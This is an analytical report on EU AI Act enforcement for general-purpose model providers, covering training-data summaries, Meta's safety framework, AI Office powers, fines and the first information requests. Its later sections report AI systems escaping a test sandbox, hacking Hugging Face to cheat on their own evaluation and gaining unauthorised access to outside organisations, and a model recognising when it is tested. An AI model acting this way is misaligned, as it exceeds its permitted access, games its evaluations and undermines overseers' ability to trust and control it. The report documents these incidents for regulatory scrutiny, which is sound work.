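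The gap analysis will contain trade secrets, and possibly details that would help an attacker. The Commission promises in its Guidelines to protect all data it obtains through supervision and monitoring, which should reassure a company worried that the Act's confidentiality rules don't cover a report it sends without being asked.

Confidentiality has limits once the Commission opens a case. Under its 2026 procedural rules, published on EUR-Lex, a company that receives preliminary findings should get non-confidential versions of all documents mentioned in the findings. If the Commission cited Larkfield's report in findings against a competitor, the competitor could see a redacted copy. Larkfield should mark its secrets from the start and keep the most sensitive material, such as its network diagrams, in separate annexes.

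The provider also has to keep the document current. Suppose Larkfield trains the model further in June 2026 and lets it operate a web browser. Because the model can now do more, the old test results may no longer support the rows on risk and evaluation. The technical file and customer guide also need changes, because the Act requires providers to keep both up to date. The security row may stay the same.

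A non-signatory can borrow the Code's timetable for updates. Signatories reassess a model before they release a deliberate change that undermines the old assessment, and they send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it. They also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed. Each update has a version number and a list of changes, which would help Larkfield show what it knew and did at a given time.

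Larkfield should not expect formal approval, and silence from the AI Office does not amount to acceptance. The company would mislead customers if it told them the Commission had cleared its model merely because it had filed a report.

### No official template or public example

The Commission's pages for providers include a Model Documentation Form, a form for signing the Code and guidance on EU SEND, but no template for a gap analysis. Non-signatories can use the Model Documentation Form for part of the work. No company outside the Code appears to have published a gap analysis, so newcomers have no accepted example to copy.

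The closest public model is a research paper, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which goes through the Code's safety measures one by one and quotes relevant passages from leading developers' public documents. A non-signatory could borrow this method but would have to redo the comparison, because the paper used the Code's third draft. The paper also relies on public commitments, whereas the AI Office can ask for internal records of what a company did.

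Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code shortly before enforcement began. As a signatory, OpenAI only has to show that it follows the Code. It doesn't have to give the legal reason why a different measure is good enough, which is the hardest entry for a company like Larkfield.

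## August 2025 to July 2026: what providers outside the Code disclosed

From 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026, providers had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not fine them for ignoring those duties. Most of the paperwork from that year is confidential, so the public training-content summaries are the best evidence of how companies behaved before enforcement. Some large developers, including Meta, also chose to publish safety frameworks and test reports.

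### Few summaries until the last month

In December 2025, four months after summaries became due for new models, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argued that OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI, all of which had signed the Code, had released major models without a meaningful summary.

In January 2026, researchers from Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla searched more systematically for training-content summaries in model repositories, legal pages and technical reports (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). They started with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, and found no summary from any of the six. Four had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed one chapter and Meta had not signed, so signing made no visible difference. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working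 out what the rules required.

The researchers did find summaries from four smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored all five documents on 242 questions, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether it gave contact details. Each answer earned 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and important questions counted for more. The researchers averaged the results into a score for transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and correct the information is) and one for usefulness (whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it).

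| Model | Developer | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | No | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | No | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | Yes | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | No | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Yes | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The best score went to a non-signatory and the worst to a signatory, but five documents are too few to compare the two groups. The Phi-4 result is also a little unfair. Microsoft did not present its document as the summary required by the Act, and no summary was due until 2027 because the model was released before August 2025. The document was still clearly poor. For example, when asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

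The researchers chose the weights themselves and treated the template's optional fields as compulsory, to reward companies that volunteered more, so a grade does not establish whether a company complied with the law. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the scores, which is less reliable than having two people score independently. They had no access to the training data, so a detailed but inaccurate summary could earn a high grade. Bria AI had an easier task than most, because it trained only on licensed data and the template asks for little detail about such data.

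Still, the good scores undermine the argument that the template is too burdensome. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, points out that small teams managed to complete the template, so well-funded laboratories should be able to as well.

Several large developers produced their first summaries only in July 2026. xAI finished its first on 8 July, and the Chinese company MiniMax followed on 22 July. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission could impose fines. These companies had made different choices about the Code but all published shortly before that deadline, so the prospect of fines probably mattered more to them than whether they had signed.

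By 7 August, researchers had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most of the 38 they had evaluated got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many providers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used, so publishers could not check whether their pages were included. Some providers were vague, saying for example that they "may" filter out illegal content.

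The AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of ticking boxes to avoid real compliance. Providers have a partial defence under recital 107, by which the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". That might excuse omitting the exact version of a dataset, but it is a much weaker excuse for omitting the main websites crawled, because the Commission specifically asks for them in its template.

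Even a complete summary might achieve little. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that data disclosure rules often fall short of their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. A newspaper can learn from a list of websites that a developer crawled its site, but not which articles the developer used or whether the developer had the right to use them.

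### Meta's summary for Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark in the EU on 8 April 2026. The model is the first of a new family and powers Meta's assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark is a second version, dated 8 July. The AI Accountability Lab could not find the first, so it is unclear whether Meta published one on time. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its image generator, Muse Image, was on time. It is dated 6 July, the day before that model's EU release.

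The Muse Spark summary covers data collected up to June 2026, even though the model came out two months earlier. Meta may have written the second version of the summary to include Muse Spark 1.1, an update whose evaluation report is dated 9 July. The Commission considers later training part of the same model, which would allow a combined summary, but readers can't tell which data Meta used for which version of the model.

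Meta confirms that it used public datasets, licensed data, private data from other companies, web crawlers, user data and synthetic data, but it gives few details about any of them. It names no public datasets, and it describes its text, its images and video, and its audio in the same words. It says the synthetic data came from "a collection of generative AI models" but doesn't identify them. In the space the template provides for the names of its crawlers and the main websites they visited, Meta links to a page for web developers.

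The link may be enough for a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of future models. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave Meta credit for naming its crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, and explaining how websites can block it with robots.txt. A publisher can't learn from either source whether Meta has already used its articles.

The copyright section is the most revealing for a company outside the Code. Meta answers "No" when asked whether it has signed a code with commitments on rights reservations. Meta is then asked what measures it took to respect those reservations. This was the natural place to outline its alternative means, but Meta repeats that it provides information about its crawlers on the developer page and adds that the page may change. Elsewhere in the summary, it says its crawlers "are designed to respect standard web protocols", but does not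 list them.

AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's summary 53.6% for transparency and 48.6% for usefulness. The section on user data scored well because Meta says plainly that it used data from Facebook and Instagram. The section on synthetic data scored 16% for transparency and 0% for usefulness.

Meta may still have an adequate copyright policy, which it can keep private. It could have sent the AI Office a full account of how it detects opt-outs. But the public summary would not persuade anyone that Meta detects them.

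### MiniMax, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary the AI Accountability Lab had found by 7 August. The company says on its *Terms & Policy* page that it publishes the summary under Article 53(1)(d) to support customers who want to use its models in the EU. A developer without a large European business may still have a commercial reason to comply, because its customers have to meet EU rules too.

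MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is more helpful than Meta's in several places. It names the company's crawler, MINIMAX_UA, and gives the approximate dates of data collection, April to December 2025. It says the crawler follows robots.txt and cannot get past paywalls or login screens. It also identifies one of the models that produced its synthetic data and names an authorised representative in the EU. But like most other developers, MiniMax lists types of website instead of domains.

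The summary was late. MiniMax released M3 in the EU on 1 June 2026 and finished version 1.0 more than seven weeks afterwards.

In the summary, MiniMax also ticks "Yes" to having signed a code with copyright commitments, but the European Commission does not list the company as a signatory. The Commission warns that some names may not appear immediately, so MiniMax could have signed too recently to be listed. It could also have misread the question or made some other mistake. Anyone who relied on the summary would think that MiniMax had made commitments the Commission has not confirmed.

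DeepSeek had disclosed much less by then. It had said that it trained the base version of its V3 model only on web pages and e-books, and that it generally used public and licensed data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* still gave it no points for explaining how it acquires data. The AI Accountability Lab later found a summary for DeepSeek-V4 and gave it a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, one of the lowest results on the lab's list.

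Summaries from ByteDance and Tencent also appear on the lab's later list. The companies may have published them only after the Commission's powers began, or the lab may have missed them at first, since it complains that the summaries are very hard to find and that it came across some by accident.

Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi are still not on that list. The open-source exemption would not excuse them from publishing a summary, but each would be in breach only if it had released a model in the EU since August 2025 without one.

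### Meta's safety framework

Meta's safety documents are far more detailed than its training summary. Meta had published a Frontier AI Framework in line with voluntary commitments it signed in May 2024. It replaced the framework on 8 April 2026, the day it released Muse Spark. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the replacement a "significantly updated and more rigorous version".

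Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sorts models into three levels based on their risk before safeguards. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack with mass casualties. It is "critical" if continued development alone could do so, or if the model would make possible a catastrophe that safeguards could not prevent. Meta promises to release a high-risk model only after safeguards have reduced its risk to "moderate or lower".

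The company doesn't say how this relates to the Code, but the two can be compared:

| Subject | What the Code asks of signatories | What Meta promises publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Limits | Measurable tiers for each main risk | Three levels, with numerical tests for some risks |
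| Report on each model | To the AI Office by release, or slightly later with an interim report | To the public, "in a timely manner" |
| Outside evaluators | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | External experts "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | Reports within 2 to 15 days | Reports of critical incidents "as appropriate" |

Meta comes closest to the Code on cyberattacks. It first gives a model simple hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as high risk and holds back the release until it has run harder tests. In one of these, the model must break into a realistic company network without setting off any alarms. An official could check whether Meta had followed this procedure.

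The limits for biological weapons look more lenient. For example, Meta says it would want a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests in one test, and at least 40% when users try typical tricks to bypass its safeguards.

The most serious gap in Meta's framework is that it leaves out manipulation. The framework covers a risk only if the harm would be immediate or irreversible, and Meta handles gradual harms through other company processes. Large-scale fraud is included, but a campaign that slowly misled voters would probably fall outside the framework. The Act defines systemic risk more broadly, so Meta would need to show the AI Office what those other processes are.

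Meta also limits its promise to protect the weights of critical-risk models to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Article 55 requires adequate protection and has no exception for cost. Meta could argue that cost helps determine what is adequate, but that argument is hard to accept for the models it considers most dangerous.

### What Meta published about Muse Spark's risks

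Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and shows how the company applied its framework. Meta says Muse Spark performs about as well as leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on most of its measures. The model almost certainly counts as one with systemic risk, so all eight duties apply.

Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, so it rated the model "high" risk before safeguards. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". The finished system refused 98% of requests in the biological test mentioned in the framework. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records that the company also rated the update high risk before safeguards and released it after applying them.

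The company also published unfavourable results. In one test of harmful tasks for AI agents, Muse Spark complied with 26% of requests, compared with about 10% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was also easier to manipulate over a long conversation than either of those models.

The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any model it had examined before. This weakens the other results, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the release decision. Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole set of tests look credible.

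The report is dated 28 April, 20 days (14 working days) after the model's release. This is within the 15 working days that the Code allows signatories who have already sent an interim report. That limit does not bind Meta, and its public report does not replace telling the AI Office how it meets Article 55. But the report would be a good basis for the rows on evaluation and biological risk in a gap analysis.

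Meta wrote the framework, ran most of the tests and decided that the results were good enough. The report is reasonable evidence that the company has a process and used it for this model, but it can't show that Meta would delay a valuable product if the results were worse.

### Whether signatories disclosed more

The training summaries allow a rough comparison. These grades come from the AI Accountability Lab's later list, which also includes summaries published after enforcement began:

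| Developer | Model | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | No | B | C+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 | Yes | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Safety chapter only | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | No | C | D+ |
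| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | No | D+ | D+ |

Meta received the same grades as Anthropic, and Nvidia, which did not sign the Code, did better than every signatory in the table. Size and openness seem to matter more than signing. Most of the highest grades on the full list went to small or publicly funded projects that release their models openly, including projects from signatories such as Pleias and non-signatories such as the Swiss AI Initiative.

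The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but for which it found none. All 46 come from signatories, including 14 from Google. But the lab evidently didn't check every non-signatory, since Alibaba and Moonshot AI appear among neither the published summaries nor the missing ones. The list therefore doesn't show that signatories comply less often. Some of the 46 also may not need their own summary. For example, OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and one document could cover both if Sol is a version of Luna.

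A more basic problem with using summaries to judge the Code is that the Code does not cover them. The grades suggest that signatories are not generally more forthcoming than other companies, but they are little evidence of whether the Code has improved the practices it does cover, such as handling copyright complaints or assessing risk.

Evidence on those subjects is much harder to find. Stelling and colleagues compared companies' safety documents with the Code before anyone had signed it, so their work can't show what changed afterwards. Signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office in confidence, so a short public document may accompany a much longer private one.

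The public record could be misleading about Meta and xAI. Only xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, but Meta might seem more open about safety because it published a long report, while xAI's model card for Grok 4.5 omits manipulation. The AI Office could have a much fuller report from xAI and nothing further from Meta, or detailed files from both.

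## Since August 2026: the AI Office's powers and its first information requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines, so the AI Office no longer depends on what companies choose to publish or send. The Commission first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal questions to companies in the US, Europe and Asia. By 6 December, it had not announced an evaluation, a required measure or a fine for any model provider.

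### Dialogue before formal powers

The AI Office normally starts by talking to the developer. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Officials might ask how a developer tests for cyber risks and point out a weakness, which the developer could then fix without a formal case. The AI Office held these dialogues throughout the first year and expected to intensify them after August. It may use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

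The Act also lets the AI Office start a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting information, access to a model or changes, but the company can't insist on one.

Outsiders can also prompt a case. Companies that build AI systems on a model may complain that its provider has breached Articles 53 to 55, as the European Commission explains in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A non-signatory's customers could therefore report it to the AI Office, for example for not telling them what its model can and cannot do. The Commission has also opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office.

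### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance, including information about a non-signatory's alternative means of compliance. If a company never sent the AI Office a gap analysis, officials can now ask how it meets each duty and set a deadline for its answer.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for any errors.

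The article sets no minimum time for a reply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets a company ask for more time if it does so before the deadline and gives reasons. The Commission then considers whether a delay would harm its investigation.

The law firm WSGR advised providers in August to decide in advance who will handle a request and who will check the facts. This matters especially for non-signatories, which have more of their own methods to describe and so more chances to make a mistake.

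### What a "simple request" means

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU.

Under EU competition law, companies can decline to answer a simple request for information, but they risk a fine if they give an incorrect or misleading answer. The Commission can compel a reply by adopting a formal decision, and an incomplete answer can then also lead to a fine. In the case described in Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request*, the Commission sent Eurofield a simple request in June 2023. It came to suspect that the reply was incomplete, partly because of evidence from unannounced inspections, and sent a second request by formal decision that October.

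Article 75a of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, makes the same distinction, but only for the finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that developed the underlying model. Neither Article 91 nor the procedural rules make this distinction for requests to model providers.

| | Request to a model provider (Art. 91) | Simple request about an AI system (Art. 75a) | Decision about an AI system (Art. 75a) |
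|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which answers can lead to a fine? | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Incorrect or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
| Must the request mention the right to go to court? | No | No | Yes |

This leaves some doubt about whether the Commission could immediately fine a provider that ignored its August letter. Under Article 91, a provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Read literally, these articles mean the Commission could do so, whatever the letter's title.

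The Commission would probably send a second request before imposing a fine. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the company risks a fine for not replying. This resembles the procedure in competition law. A company fined without a second request could argue that the word "simple" led it to believe the reply was voluntary, but the argument would be weak if the letter mentioned a duty to answer.

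When the AI Office inspects a company over an AI system, Article 75a also lets its officials enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal rooms. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, give it no similar power. But Meta offers an assistant built on its own model, so the AI Office could use both sets of powers to supervise the company.

### Testing the model itself

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model directly if the company has provided insufficient information or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A non-signatory whose written explanation fails to convince the AI Office could therefore face an evaluation.

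The European Commission must adopt a decision that sets out the kind of access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for much more access than ordinary customers get, including access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on. Evaluators may also need to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. Access can extend to everything the company's employees can use.

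The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could see which questions they asked and train the next version of its model to answer them well.

Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. When the Commission checks their independence, it looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert, giving its reasons. These conditions could make suitable experts hard to find, because many people who can test advanced models have recently worked for the companies that build them.

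An evaluation could answer questions that documents do not. Meta reported, for example, that Muse Spark refused 98% of dangerous requests in a biological test. An evaluator could write new requests, spend longer trying to bypass the refusals, and test a version without safeguards. The result would be useful whether or not the company had signed the Code.

### Required measures and binding commitments

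Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a systemic risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Asked by journalists about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

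Recalling a model makes most sense when the provider runs it on its own servers and can switch it off. A provider that has published the weights can remove the download page but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue about the risk. If the provider offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. Christoph compares this to competition cases, where companies often promise to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement.

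A company that refused to sign the Code could therefore end up with commitments stricter than the Code's. Suppose a non-signatory reports cyberattacks on critical infrastructure within seven days, and the AI Office considers that delay a serious risk. The company could offer to report within two days, which is the Code's limit. Once the Commission made that commitment binding, the company could not withdraw from it, whereas a signatory can withdraw from the Code.

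In an emergency, the procedural rules allow the Commission to adopt interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one based on a first look at the evidence, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. A company might challenge such an order in court, because the provision of the Act that lets the Commission lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines does not mention interim measures.

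### What the Commission can fine

The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four failures. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- breaches a duty in the Act;
- ignores a request for documents or information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission requires under Article 93;
- refuses to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

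Breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for ignoring a measure that goes beyond the Act. Nor can it fine a non-signatory merely for using another method to comply. But it could fine a non-signatory for carelessly giving the AI Office a false description of its cybersecurity, even if that cybersecurity is adequate.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

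| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion |

For the company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum fine equals 7.5% of turnover. Article 101 has no lower ceiling for small companies, so even a developer with almost no revenue could in theory face a fine of €15 million. But the fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. A small developer that published its training summary a month late is unlikely to be fined anything near the maximum.

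Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Annexes that only provide evidence don't count towards the limit, so a non-signatory could attach its test results and logs. Its legal argument that its measures are adequate would probably have to fit into the 50 pages.

The company itself sees only redacted copies of other companies' documents, but a few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents in the Commission's file without redactions. A company that voluntarily gives the Commission documents for such a case accepts that these lawyers and experts may see them unredacted. The Court of Justice can review any fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

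The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuous. If a provider published an overdue summary on 1 October 2026, the Commission would have until October 2031. If the Commission sent another request about the summary in March 2028, a new five-year period would begin, but the final limit would be October 2036 unless a court case suspended the time limit. A provider that hears nothing for a year or two could therefore still be fined.

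### Where signing the Code matters in law

The Commission can request information, test models and require measures whether or not a company has signed the Code. It can send Google and Meta the same questions, and both face the same maximum fine. In law, signing affects how a company can prove compliance and how the Commission sets a fine.

When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must take into account commitments that the provider made in a code of practice. The article doesn't specify that these commitments reduce the fine, and under the Guidelines they are only a possible mitigating factor.

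Signing the Safety and Security chapter gives a company a real advantage when the Commission sets a fine, but the advantage may be small. If a signatory reports a serious incident three weeks late but otherwise follows the chapter, with outside evaluators and clear limits on risk, the Commission could reduce its fine because it signed and otherwise complied. A company that reports equally late and has comparable safeguards but never signed could still argue that those safeguards made its infringement less serious, since the Commission has to consider "the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement" in every case.

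Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider binding commitments under Article 93(3). A non-signatory can therefore get similar credit by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. This option is available only once the AI Office is already concerned about a systemic risk, so it does not help a company whose only problem is its copyright policy.

### The requests of 24 August

The procedural rules came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Two weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, described them to Euractiv that week.

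The AI Office sent one set of questions to some of the companies that develop the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape from, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

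The other set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright. According to Virkkunen, the Commission contacted developers that had not published the training-content summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Many large developers had published their first summaries only a few weeks earlier.

Other accounts differ slightly. In Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, a spokesman says that "more than 30" companies received requests on at least one of these subjects. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The accounts are consistent if all the companies received the copyright questions and some also received the safety questions.

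The Commission has not named the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* describes the requests as a step before a possible formal investigation, so receiving one does not mean a company has broken the law.

Mätzler concludes that the AI Office expected companies by then to have checked which rules apply, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way of "complying with its three chapters". The quoted phrase is Mätzler's own and may be shorthand for the duties that the chapters cover. Taken literally, it would be wrong, because a non-signatory has to comply with the Act, not the Code's chapters.

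### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed questions known so far went to two companies that have signed the whole Code. In July 2026, two OpenAI models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a secure test environment and reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

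Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both.

In November, the news site Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked for more details: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the summary in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

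Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be the first formal step towards a possible fine, though the Commission could still close them without one.

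Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this question about models that escape from a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which helps the companies if the models were unreleased. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from a model's development. The Commission could argue that this duty would mean little if it did not cover a dangerous test.

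The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might rely on this, since the models attacked real organisations, but the argument is awkward because neither company meant to test its models on them.

### Do non-signatories face closer scrutiny?

In July 2025, the Commission warned non-signatories to expect more information requests than signatories. In May 2026, Christoph thought that visibly unequal treatment would give companies such as Meta a reason to sign the Code. The first four months of enforcement only weakly support the prediction.

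Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent its questions to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. She said the copyright questions went to providers that had not published a summary or had not responded to informal questions. She did not list signing the Code among the criteria. Either copyright criterion could apply to a signatory, because the Code does not cover the summary and several signatories published theirs late. A non-signatory that had published a good summary and answered the informal questions might have received no copyright questions.

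The number of letters shows that non-signatories received some of them. The Commission's list had 22 names at the time, including xAI. Since more than 30 companies received requests, at least nine must have been outside the Code, unless the list was out of date:

31 − 22 = 9

This doesn't show that non-signatories were more likely to receive a request, because nobody has published the number of providers outside the Code. If there were 100, the share of them that received a request could be anywhere from 9%, if all 22 signatories also received one, to 31%, if no signatory did.

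Signatories could still have benefited indirectly from earlier dialogue. They send the AI Office reports on their models and meet its officials in the Signatory Taskforce, so they have more opportunities to answer questions before the Office needs to make a formal request. The Office could therefore send more formal requests to non-signatories without considering whether a provider had signed the Code.

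The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic even though both had signed every chapter of the Code of Practice, and both now face possible formal proceedings. Signing doesn't protect a company after a serious incident. These two cases don't show that signatories face closer scrutiny in general, because the AI Office had an obvious reason to question both companies.

Borak mentions hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but press reports name only Anthropic and OpenAI as having been questioned about incidents. Meta's case may have been less serious, or the AI Office may have questioned the company without the press finding out. If Meta had a comparable incident and received no questions, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

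So far, the AI Office seems to have responded mainly to specific problems, such as a missing document, an unanswered email or an escaped model. This is a sensible way to start. But Section 5.1 concerns the whole life of a model, and the AI Office has had formal powers for only a few months, so it could send non-signatories more detailed questions once it has dealt with the most obvious failures.

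### A small staff and a secret list

The AI Office has limited capacity for such questions. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, to help with testing and evaluation.

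This shortage may partly explain the choice of recipients. An official can check in minutes whether a company has published a training summary, but a team of specialists could need weeks to judge whether Meta's own limits on biological risk are adequate. A non-signatory with complete paperwork may therefore escape close scrutiny for some time, even if its safety measures are weak. If the AI Office does examine those measures, officials may prefer to compare them with the Code because they already know it well.

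In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others point out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to use all its powers where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Better checks would matter both for companies that signed the Code and for those that didn't, since the AI Office gets most of its information from the companies in either case.

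The lack of fines does not by itself show that enforcement is weak. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first proceedings against X within months of August 2023, when that law's main duties took effect for the largest platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would follow a similar timetable.

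Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to testing the prediction. The Commission has good reasons not to publish companies' answers, which may contain trade secrets or details of security weaknesses. It would reveal much less by publishing how many signatories and non-signatories of the Code received requests in August, and how many questions each group received.

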